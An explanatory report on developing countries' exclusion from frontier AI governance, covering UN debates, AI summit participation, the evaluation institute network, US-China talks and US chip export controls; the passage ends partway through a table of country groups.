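# Perceived exclusion of developing countries from frontier AI governance

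## What does exclusion from frontier AI governance mean?

Frontier AI governance consists of the laws, agreements, standards, company policies and access decisions that determine how companies build, test and release the most capable AI models. Many governments in developing countries say that a few powerful states and companies are deciding these matters without them. When the UN Security Council met on September 23, 2026, to discuss the dangers of such models, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), rejected the role of "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" for developing countries. She also objected to their simply receiving standards they had no adequate part in creating, according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News.

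France, which held the Council's presidency, had called the meeting. It was the Council's first on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Executives from three leading AI companies briefed the members, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The DRC had begun a two-year term as an elected member in January, so Wagner was not complaining of absence from this meeting.

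### The technology and who makes it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model stops being frontier AI when better ones appear. A few companies build these models, mostly in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known) and China (DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others).

Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres, and the supply chain for those chips depends on a few firms. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading chips. TSMC makes them, mainly in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch firm ASML and memory that comes largely from South Korea. Huawei leads a Chinese effort to do without this supply chain. Developing countries mostly supply raw materials or carry out the final stages of production. The DRC mines tantalum, a metal used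 in circuit-board capacitors, and Malaysia packages and tests chips. The finished hardware is concentrated in a few places. The United States has almost half of the world's data centres, according to a count cited in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026), while only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet.

An export control is a rule requiring government permission to send a technology abroad or give foreigners access to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the most important rules for AI chips. BIS ranks chips chiefly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000. Since January 2026, an exporter shipping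 a chip from the United States to China can get case-by-case review if the chip scores below 21,000, stays under a limit on memory bandwidth and meets other conditions (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*). If the chip scores above 21,000, officials presume that they will refuse permission.

A trained model is a large file of numbers called parameters or weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes this file, so anyone with the hardware can run and adapt the model without permission. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the file private and lets users reach the model only through servers it controls, so it can cut them off. According to the legal news site JD Supra, a US rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide for the parameters of closed-weight models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more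 operations. The rule did not require licences for open weights, which a licence would do little to contain because anyone can already download them.

Governments write only some of the rules. In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, argues that a small number of private companies make many of the important decisions: what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it. He adds that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. Companies exercise their control partly through developer-led safety arrangements, which are safety policies, testing schemes or access programmes that they design and run. They may also choose a restricted release, in which a model goes only to users whom its developer or a government has approved.

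### Which countries count as developing

Developing countries are low- and middle-income countries. Most belong to the G77, a coalition which 77 states founded at the UN in 1964 and which now has more than 130 members. "Global South" is a looser term. Okolo and Raji prefer "Global Majority", which they define by a history of economic marginalisation and racialisation across Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania, rather than by income.

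Several of the countries that matter most to AI are hard to classify as developing or developed, whichever definition is used. China negotiates alongside the G77, but it hosts frontier developers and has a veto in the Security Council. India and Brazil are G77 members, but their large domestic markets and technical capacity give them bargaining power that Malawi lacks. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are also members, but they are rich and can pay for data centres on a scale that few European states could match. US export rules differ even among these three. *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the BIS country list behind the rules, places Saudi Arabia and Qatar in the restricted Country Group D, but not the Emirates.

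A statement about "developing countries" that is true of the DRC can be quite wrong for India. Complaints about chips in the UN debate are especially likely to be true of some developing countries and not others.

### Three kinds of exclusion

The simplest kind of exclusion is having no delegate in a forum that adopts principles or standards that will affect your country. In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, Sumaya Nur Adan counted the developing countries in two of the bodies where early discussions took place. The OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, had four among its 38 members: Mexico, Turkey, Colombia and Costa Rica. The Global Partnership on AI had five among its 29, and Senegal was the only African one. According to a 2024 UN estimate cited by Chesterman, the seven G7 states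 were party to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while a hundred other states were party to none. Absence is easy to count, which may be why it gets so much attention. But these counts give every initiative equal weight, and most of the documents are not binding.

A country can also be present without influence, when its delegate attends and speaks but the outcome is the same as it would have been anyway. This is much harder to establish, since a country that got what it wanted may have persuaded the others or merely agreed with them. The DRC at the Security Council is still a fairly clear case. Wagner spoke at a briefing, and the five permanent members can veto any resolution that might follow one. The United States, one of the five, also rejected the idea that such forums should govern AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the meeting that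 international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reported.

Almost every state, rich or poor, is excluded from AI companies' decisions. Latvia, a high-income country, was on the Council at the same time as the DRC and had no more power over when OpenAI releases a model. But Latvia has a vote on European Union law, and the EU's AI Act binds companies that want to sell there. The DRC's market is too small to give it similar influence over the companies. This difference in indirect influence describes the DRC's position better than its Council membership does.

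The remaining kind is denial of the technology itself, where a government or company refuses to supply chips, models or services. This also affects the DRC, which is in Country Group D:5, the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo. Advanced chips need a US licence to go there, and Flanagan and colleagues note that in most circumstances officials presume they will refuse licences for that group. Under BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, a firm headquartered in a D:5 country needs a licence even for chips it would install elsewhere, so a Congolese company building a data centre in Kenya would have to apply. The DRC is on the list because of armed conflict, which has nothing to do with AI, but its buyers still face these restrictions.

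Most developing countries have few AI chips because the chips, and the electricity to run them, cost more than local users can pay, not because anyone has denied them access. A researcher in Lagos with no hardware may see little point in this distinction, but it matters for policy because lifting an export control does nothing for a country that cannot afford the chips.

Countries that face one kind of exclusion do not always face the other two. Nigeria belonged to neither the OECD nor the Global Partnership on AI when Adan wrote, but it is outside Country Group D, and under the enforcement policy of mid-2026 an ordinary Nigerian company could import advanced chips without a US licence. The DRC has a seat on the Security Council, but the US applies a presumption of refusal to chip exports there. China is influential, but it has been denied chips for years. BIS's *Revision to License Review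 Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the treatment of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips in January 2026.

### Why belief matters as well as fact

A government acts on the position it believes it is in, and that belief can be reasonable even when it is wrong. For example, a January 2025 US rule extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the extension, but as of April 2026 the requirement was still in the regulations. A lawyer advising the government of Kenya would correctly find that chips going to Nairobi need a licence under the regulations, even though nobody is enforcing the requirement. Since non-enforcement is only a policy, Washington could drop it at short notice, so the Kenyan government would have grounds for feeling insecure even while the chips were arriving.

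Exclusion can also go unnoticed. Four years before the 2026 General Assembly, five delegations raised AI in their speeches; in 2026, 128 did. Developing countries had no larger share in AI governance in 2022, so what grew was attention. (The figure counts any mention of AI, friendly or hostile, and should not be read as 128 complaints.)

A mistaken belief in exclusion can damage an agreement as much as a correct one. Better information may cure a mistaken belief, but if the country really is excluded, the agreement needs different terms. A country that believes it is excluded may turn to defection, which means leaving an arrangement, refusing to join it, or breaking its rules while nominally inside it. How tempting this is depends on the country's outside option, which is what it can obtain if it stays out, such as chips from another supplier or an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw.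 A country may instead prefer hedging, which means keeping ties with competing powers or institutions to avoid depending on one. If enough states follow common AI rules and institutions separate from another group's, they form a governance bloc.

### Having a say and getting good results

Legitimacy is the belief among those subject to an arrangement that it has the right to make rules for them. Because it is a matter of belief, fairness is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A country can also obey rules without considering them legitimate. If it complies because it fears losing its chip supply, it will presumably stop when it finds another supplier.

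A country may accept a rule it would not have chosen because it took part in making it, through a vote or at least a hearing that could have changed the outcome. It may also accept a rule it had no part in making because the rule leaves it better off. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called these two sources of acceptance input and output legitimacy. The Global Positioning System is accepted almost entirely for its results. The US government runs it and no other state has a vote, but phones everywhere rely on it because it works and is free to use. China and the European Union still built their own systems, partly to avoid depending on a service Washington controls.

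The two sources conflict in AI agreements. A small group can usually act faster, which helps results, but every state it leaves out loses its say. Governments in the 2026 debates often wanted both. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reported that Pakistan backed calls to slow frontier development while warning that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked that any agreement put safety first and be "worthy of global trust", according to *From Ai to 'Killer Robots'* (allAfrica, 2026).

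Safety agreements have particular difficulty winning acceptance through their results, because nobody can point to a disaster that did not happen. Their drawbacks are easy to see, such as a chip order that needs a licence or a model that a hospital in Dhaka cannot use. A country with no say in an agreement has to take its benefit on trust from the states and companies that gain most from it. Giving that country a say would not guarantee that the agreement works. Every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on AI do not bind companies. An inclusive body that failed to prevent a catastrophe would soon lose its standing.

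### A few years or a few generations

The case for a small group is strong if the arrangement is short-lived. Adan, who favours inclusion, acknowledges that fewer parties reach consensus more easily and that most of the danger comes, for now, from the few countries that host the leading developers. Adan also notes that rules that begin in a small group can spread later, as the OECD's plan for a global minimum tax did when it grew to include more than 130 countries. If the world needed only five years of restraint while researchers made AI safer, agreement between the United States, China and a few companies might be enough. The DRC's objections would then raise a question of justice but have little effect on whether the arrangement held.

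The calculation changes over time, which Adan attributes mainly to diffusion. As development gets cheaper and knowledge spreads, capabilities that a few countries have today reach many more. A single country can then expose all the others to some dangers, for example by failing to stop the publication of software for designing biological weapons. Even a small yearly chance that a country defects also adds up to a large one over decades.

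Weak countries can also become powerful. India was under British rule in 1945, when the victors of the Second World War settled the Security Council's permanent seats. It is now the world's most populous country and has nuclear weapons, but it still has no permanent seat. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, found it ironic that a body whose permanent membership still reflects 1945 was debating a technology that moves faster than diplomacy. The Council has nonetheless lasted eighty years, so unequal arrangements do not necessarily collapse, though it has struggled to act when its permanent members disagree.

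An arrangement that must last for generations may therefore require consent from countries that could not obstruct it today. This depends on AI continuing to diffuse. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported that Guterres, speaking in Barbados in November 2026, called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". If that power stays with the few who hold it, they could enforce rules on other countries for a long time without their consent, and the excluded countries would have a stronger grievance but less ability to act on it.

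## Which countries take part in AI summits and other forums?

The usual evidence that developing countries are missing from AI governance is the UN estimate that Chesterman cited, which comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. This expert group picked seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and checked which of the 193 UN member states had joined each one. It found that 118 had joined none of them and only the G7 members had joined all seven.

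### The count of 118 absent states

The sample consisted of the OECD and G20 AI principles (both 2019), the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024), a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022), a statement by G7 ministers (2023), and the declarations from the first two AI summits, at Bletchley Park (2023) and Seoul (2024). A state generally counted as a party if it had endorsed the text, but belonging to the EU or the African Union was not enough.

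The absent states included 48 of the 54 in Africa, 44 of the 54 in the UN's Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Only one of the 23 Eastern European states was absent. All 29 states in the Western European and Others group, which includes Canada and Australia, had joined at least one initiative. Another 21 states had joined only one.

Some of this pattern results from which initiatives were sampled. Only G7 members can issue a G7 statement, so no other state could have taken part in all seven. The Council of Europe's drafting group was mostly European, so San Marino, with about 34,000 people, counts as a participant, while Bangladesh, with more than 170 million, does not.

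The group also deliberately left out UN texts. UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and the General Assembly passed two AI resolutions in 2024, the first of them unanimously. If the group had counted these, almost every state would have been in at least one initiative. People often omit this qualification when they repeat the figure. Lennon, in *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance*, an article for the UN's own news service, wrote that the 118 had joined none of the significant "international" initiatives of recent years. But the UN texts were mostly about ethics and development, and a government that wanted to discuss the dangers of the most capable models in 2023 had to attend the Bletchley summit.

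The count of 118 states in none of the sampled texts is also out of date. The fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, produced a declaration with far more endorsers than any text in the sample. The list published with the declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) includes 28 of the 118, among them Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Tanzania and Cuba. Adding the declaration to the sample would leave roughly 90 states in none of the texts, about 40 of them African. All 193 UN member states could also attend the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026.

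### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The summits have no fixed membership. Each host has decided whom to invite and what to discuss, so the guest list has changed with the host.

| Summit | States present | Who signed the main declaration | Notable refusals or absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28, plus the EU | All of them | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | About 28, plus the EU | 27 states and the EU | China |
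| Paris, February 2025 | More than 100 | 61 | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 118 | 86 states, the EU and a UN agency at first; a few more later | Nigeria, South Africa |

The Bletchley summit was small, but it included developing countries. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit confirmed governments and organisations* lists Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda, as well as China. Their governments signed the same declaration as the others. The UK set the agenda, which was about risks from frontier models. A minister told the UK Parliament that, while preparing for the summit, the government had gathered views from hundreds of UK stakeholders and encouraged the leading AI developers to publish their safety policies.

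Fewer countries took part in the more practical work. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, an African policy institute's comparison of the four summits, reports that ten countries and several leading companies signed a separate statement on safety testing. The Seoul summit, which South Korea and the UK hosted jointly, was similar. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India and Indonesia signed the ministerial declaration, which added innovation and inclusivity to the safety agenda. But no developing country signed the statement of intent on safety science, which led to the network of government safety institutes. Its ten national signatories were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

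France invited far more countries to the Paris summit, made India co-chair and shifted the focus towards jobs, investment and AI in the public interest. Sixty-one countries signed the declaration, but the United States, which has the most frontier developers, and the UK, which started the summit series, refused.

India then made development the theme of its summit. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) put attendance at about 118 countries, which matches the UN count only by coincidence. The declaration was endorsed by 86 countries and two international organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, as India's IT minister explained in Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), though many reports counted all 88 as countries. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala signed within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global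 organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that both the US and China endorsed the text, which had not happened at the Seoul or Paris summits.

About 40 of the 87 states on the published list of signatories are low- or middle-income countries, and only twelve are African. Nigeria, which had signed at Bletchley and Seoul, is not on the list. Research ICT Africa puts the Global South's share of signatories at 75%, which is too high, and the Global North's at 35%, which would bring the total to 110%.

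### Who writes the texts and who can afford to attend

A longer list of signatories does not show that the additional countries changed anything. One test of influence is who sees a draft while it can still change. Before the New Delhi summit, officials in Brussels circulated a revised text to a working party of EU member states, with the number of participating countries still blank (Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026)). India may well have sent drafts to many other governments. But EU members have a standing group of telecommunications officials who can review such a document line by line and agree on changes, while a ministry in The Gambia or Bhutan probably has one or two people who follow AI along with all other digital issues.

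The summits have no permanent secretariat. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, point out that the summit series also has no governing framework, no agreed way to choose hosts and no way to check whether participants keep their promises. They are mainly concerned with civil society groups and academics, who received many more invitations in New Delhi but had little part in setting the agenda. The organisers admitted no one from civil society on the day that Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke, when heads of state and company executives were present. The lack of continuity between summits must also be hard on small governments, since each new host brings new themes and new working groups to staff.

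Travel is another obstacle. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief from the developing countries' own think tank in Geneva, notes that the first two sessions of the UN dialogue are in Geneva and New York, where visas and logistics cause difficulties for many delegates. It calls for organisers to pay for developing countries to take part and to hold later sessions in the Global South. The next AI summit, in 2027, is also in Geneva, and the United Arab Emirates has said it will host the one after that.

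India's experience is the best evidence that a developing country can have influence. As host, it made access to computing, skills and local innovation the core of a declaration that the United States and China both accepted. But its influence was over wording. In the declaration, governments only "take note" of a voluntary charter on access to AI resources, and Research ICT Africa found little in the text about how to close gaps in infrastructure, compute or funding. India's success is also weak evidence of what Mozambique could achieve, since Mozambique signed the same document without India's market or its control of the programme.

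The G7 summit at Évian in June 2026 gave a few developing countries a more limited role. France invited India, Kenya, Brazil and Egypt as partners, along with South Korea, and invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce and other companies to a working lunch with the leaders. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the G7's own leaders adopted the nine declarations.

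### Did a bigger summit mean less safety?

The word "safety" does not appear in the New Delhi declaration. In its two short paragraphs on "secure and trusted AI", the signatories recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks. They make no commitment on testing models before release and do not mention loss of human control. Safety gets far less attention than it did at Bletchley, where countries met because of frontier risk.

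A conference of a hundred governments will probably spend more time on electricity and training than one of ten governments that host AI companies or testing institutes. Consultations before the UN dialogue offer some support for this. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

The timing does not fit very well, however. The agenda had begun to widen in Seoul, when attendance was no larger than at Bletchley, and France shifted it much further in Paris. The safety institute network, which had only one developing country among its members, removed "safety" from its name when it met in San Diego in December 2025. Changing priorities in the countries that build and test the models therefore explain at least part of the decline. A smaller summit in 2026 would also have needed American agreement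 and might have produced an equally thin text.

The agenda also broadened in New Delhi, where AI companies pledged to strengthen the evaluation of their models across languages and cultures. This matters for safety if a model refuses a dangerous request in English but complies with it in another language. Research ICT Africa wants safety work to cover AI-enabled hate campaigns and election interference, which it says are already common in its region. These concerns need not displace work on catastrophic risk, but they did little to restore it in New Delhi because the companies' pledges were voluntary and no new group of governments formed to follow them up.

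### The network of safety institutes

Government institutes that test advanced models work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The UK became its coordinator when the name changed, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

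Its ten members in July 2026 were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US (AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). Kenya is the only developing country among them and still the only African member. India, Brazil and China are not members.

Belonging to this network may matter more than signing a summit declaration, because its members are deciding how to measure what a model can do. In July they completed their first guidance on best practice, which covers choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full capabilities and making results comparable. It is meant for independent evaluators, but companies and regulators elsewhere may well adopt the same methods. The guidance is voluntary, though a country without its own testers has little other guidance to rely on.

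Kenya's seat does not prove that it shapes this work. Institutes in Singapore, Canada and France wrote the three discussion papers published alongside the guidance. The French paper discusses what evaluators should do when short of time, compute and expertise, a subject on which Kenya presumably has something to contribute. The American institute will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency to which it belongs.

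### Talks between the United States and China

The smallest forum is a planned dialogue between the US and China on the risks and benefits of AI. The two countries agreed to it in September 2026, with a round of talks in November, and also agreed to open a channel for communication about AI, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), which summarised a Reuters report. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

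When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

Other countries also have an interest in any AI alerts between the United States and China, because an American model that began to behave dangerously might be running in Jakarta and Nairobi as well as in Shanghai. Neither government has said whether it would tell a third country about such an alert.

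China publicly maintains that AI governance should be open to everyone. On November 16, a few days before the Trump-Xi meeting made the news, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an AI declaration by the US and nine other countries. Spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed and exclusive small circles (Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026)). *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report from a Chinese-led programme, makes the same case at length and proposes a system centred on the UN. A hotline between China and the US, the two main producers of frontier AI, could be consistent with this position, but it suggests that both governments think some matters are best handled in private.

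### The case for small groups

The simplest argument for limiting how many countries take part is speed. The UN advisory body recommended a global policy dialogue in September 2024, and governments held its first session 22 months later, in July 2026. The UN's scientific panel on AI estimates that the capacity of AI agents for software work doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, it doubled between three and five times in those 22 months. A small group can meet within days in an emergency, though it can still work slowly. The safety institutes, for example, took until 2026 to finish their first guidance.

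Small groups can also keep secrets. In its paper for the network, Canada's safety institute argued for openness about how evaluators test models but would withhold sensitive material, such as data on biological or cyber weapons and details of how to defeat a model's safeguards. Nobody could sensibly circulate that material to 193 delegations. The need for secrecy is a good reason to restrict who reads it, but a much weaker reason to restrict who decides which risks are acceptable, since a government can vote on a rule without seeing the sensitive details.

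The strongest argument for small forums is that some agreements depend mainly on a few countries. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. An agreement to limit the training of frontier models would achieve little without both countries, and for now it would achieve a good deal even if no others joined. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about military AI in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, saying that no broader consensus is possible until these two countries agree. They recommend starting with a core group and expanding it, and warn that larger groups have less common ground.

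### The case for inclusion

Adan, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, accepts most of this as a description of the present, but her argument is mainly about what happens later. She argues that governments that take part from the start are more likely to stay committed, and that early participants can spot features of an agreement that others will never accept. For instance, poor countries can see rules that focus on stopping the spread of technology as rules against development. She also argues that leaving countries out gives rivals a chance to organise them, and points to the AI study group that the BRICS countries announced in 2023.

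Two of her historical examples are weaker than they seem. She cites the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement as treaties that faltered because rich countries negotiated them among themselves. Developing countries did distrust both, but France's withdrawal did much to end the first in 1998, and the European Parliament voted down the second in 2012. The two cases are better evidence that closed negotiations provoke opposition within rich countries than that excluded states can defeat a treaty.

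Adan's point about expertise has held up better. Workers in developing countries label much of the data used to train AI, and their governments face problems that are rare in California, such as moderating content in languages with little training data. Tests designed without people from these countries can miss failures that occur only there. Adan also makes an ethical argument that people should have some say in the rules for a technology that will change their jobs, elections and schools, even if the rules would work without their input.

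Inclusion matters most when an agreement requires many states to act. Two governments can pause their own companies' training runs, but they cannot make the police in a third country investigate the misuse of an open-weight model. As the number of such tasks grows, the countries that have to carry them out gain a practical claim, as well as a moral one, to help write the rules.

### Could the summits do both?

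Just before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) proposed a compromise in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. Countries with advanced AI capabilities would deal with frontier model governance in one track, together with the leading companies, and a wider set of countries would discuss public benefits in another. Adan is among the memo's thirty or so authors, though, according to a note, they do not all agree with every recommendation.

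The plan would keep other topics from crowding out the safety agenda, but it would also formalize an arrangement in which some countries attend without having influence. Members of the core track would choose the hosts from among themselves, set the agenda on frontier AI, and help decide whom to invite to the other track. A country in the wider group could speak about AI in schools but would have no part in deciding how much risk its schools should accept from the models they use.

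Which developing countries could take part would depend largely on the entry criteria, which the memo leaves open. If members needed jurisdiction over a company building state-of-the-art models, almost every developing country would be excluded for the foreseeable future. The memo also suggests counting established or developing regulatory frameworks. Kenya could plausibly qualify on that basis, and Nigeria or Bangladesh could work towards qualifying without first having to build a frontier model.

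## How do US chip export controls affect developing countries?

US export controls can keep chips out of a country, whereas missing a summit deprives its government of a chance to speak. Exclusion through export controls is also easier to check, because the rules specify which destinations require a licence.

### Why US law covers chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, is subject to US export controls even if it goes from a TSMC factory in Taiwan to a server assembler and then to a data centre in Jakarta without entering the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over foreign-made items whose makers relied on certain American technology, software or equipment. The rule covers all Nvidia chips because advanced chip factories all use American machines and chip designers use American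 software. This authority continues after the first sale. A company in Singapore may need a US licence to resell H100s to a buyer in Vietnam (a "reexport"), and a company in Jakarta may need one to sell them to another company there (an "in-country transfer").

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces chip export controls abroad through the Entity List, a blacklist of companies that cannot receive American technology without a licence. BIS has no police in countries such as Indonesia, but a data-centre operator there that ignored the rules would risk losing its next order of chips and the maintenance for its existing ones.

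The exporter normally applies for the licence. It first checks whether the chip is controlled. The control covers data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and some weaker chips with high performance for their area. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The exporter then checks the chip's destination, where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, and what the buyer will use the chip for. If any of these triggers a licence requirement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews the application with the State, Defense and Energy departments. Officials may judge each case on its facts or start from a presumption of refusal. The buyer's government has no formal role in the process.

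A licence requirement can hurt a buyer even if officials approve most applications. A company that has borrowed to build a data centre pays interest while it waits for its chips to be approved, an expense that a competitor in a country without the requirement avoids.

### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to ration AI chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, but relaxed the requirement for places and companies that the US government trusted. This divided countries into three groups, which commentators called tiers.

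The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 others. Ten were EU members (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), and the rest were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS said it had chosen places whose governments prevent chips from being diverted to forbidden users and whose companies would use advanced AI to further shared security interests. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence once they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The tier included no developing countries, but it also left out Switzerland, Israel, Singapore and the EU's other 17 members.

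The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), including China and Russia as well as the DRC and Haiti. The existing strict rules stayed in place for all of them. The remaining countries, including India, Brazil, Kenya and Poland, were in the middle tier.

Each middle-tier country received the same default allocation for 2025 to 2027, which was 790 million TPP. In H100s, that is

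790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 chips.

India, with 1.4 billion people, and Bhutan, with fewer than a million, had the same limit. Running together at 40% of their peak speed, 50,000 H100s would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two months, reaching the amount of training at which the rule's controls on closed-weight models began. BIS said the allocation would let companies develop any model short of the frontier. By this arithmetic, that is a fair description if a country pooled nearly all its chips.

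India could plausibly have reached the limit. By late 2025 its government's AI programme had arranged access to about 38,000 processors of various makes, not counting private companies' purchases. The limit would have mattered very little to Malawi, because 50,000 H100s at $25,000 to $30,000 each would cost at least $1.25 billion, roughly a tenth of the country's yearly output, excluding buildings and power lines.

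There were also ways around the allocation:

- **Small orders.** An exporter could send one buyer up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, after notifying BIS. These chips did not count against the national limit.
- **Trusted companies from the top tier.** A company with "universal" validated status could build data centres in many countries, as long as it kept no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any single country outside the top tier.
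- **Trusted companies from elsewhere.** A company based in the middle tier could win "national" validated status by meeting strict security standards, and then receive far more chips, up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.
- **Government agreements.** A country could roughly double its allocation by agreeing security measures with Washington.

The rule also added no new restrictions on using a model over the internet. A hospital in Nairobi, for example, could still have paid to use an American model running in Virginia.

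For most developing countries, the small-order exception would have mattered more than the allocation, since few African universities could spend $40 million a year on chips. Companies in the middle tier that wanted to build large data centres would have faced a greater disadvantage. Microsoft could have put many more chips in Nairobi than a Kenyan competitor without validated status.

### Objections and the decision not to enforce it

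The rule never affected anyone in this way, because BIS announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the measure that later replaced the rule, attributes the pressure against the rule to industry and to US partners and allies. Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness. The European Commission objected that it divided the EU's single market, because a company in Warsaw would face limits that did not apply in Berlin.

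BIS said it rescinded the rule partly because the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. This is a rare case of the US government citing resentment at exclusion to explain a change in policy. But the resentful countries included Poland, Switzerland and Israel, and a large American company sided with them, so it is hard to tell whether complaints from developing countries alone would have had any effect.

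BIS's decision to stop enforcing the Diffusion Rule also made it unclear when Chinese companies needed licences to buy chips outside China. Earlier rules had required licences for these purchases, but the Diffusion Rule had rewritten those provisions. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, nobody knew how many chips had gone to such buyers in the year before BIS clarified the requirement in its guidance of May 31, 2026.

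### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, three days after its release. It deleted the worldwide licence requirement, so ordinary chip imports to Kenya, for example, now need no US licence in law as well as in practice. The rule also removed the controls on model parameters (a June 2026 order on Anthropic's models was a separate measure). BIS replaced the three tiers with requirements for particular countries and particular customers.

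Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences because BIS considers that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". All but Singapore are developing countries. Chips going to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says these reports are monthly.

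BIS also restored the older requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which predate the AI controls, as Morrison Foerster explains. The table shows the main developing countries in these groups in January 2025. Each country appears in only one row, even if it belonged to several groups.

| Group | Reason for listing | Main developing countries, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| D:1 | National security | Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Moldova, Mongolia, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
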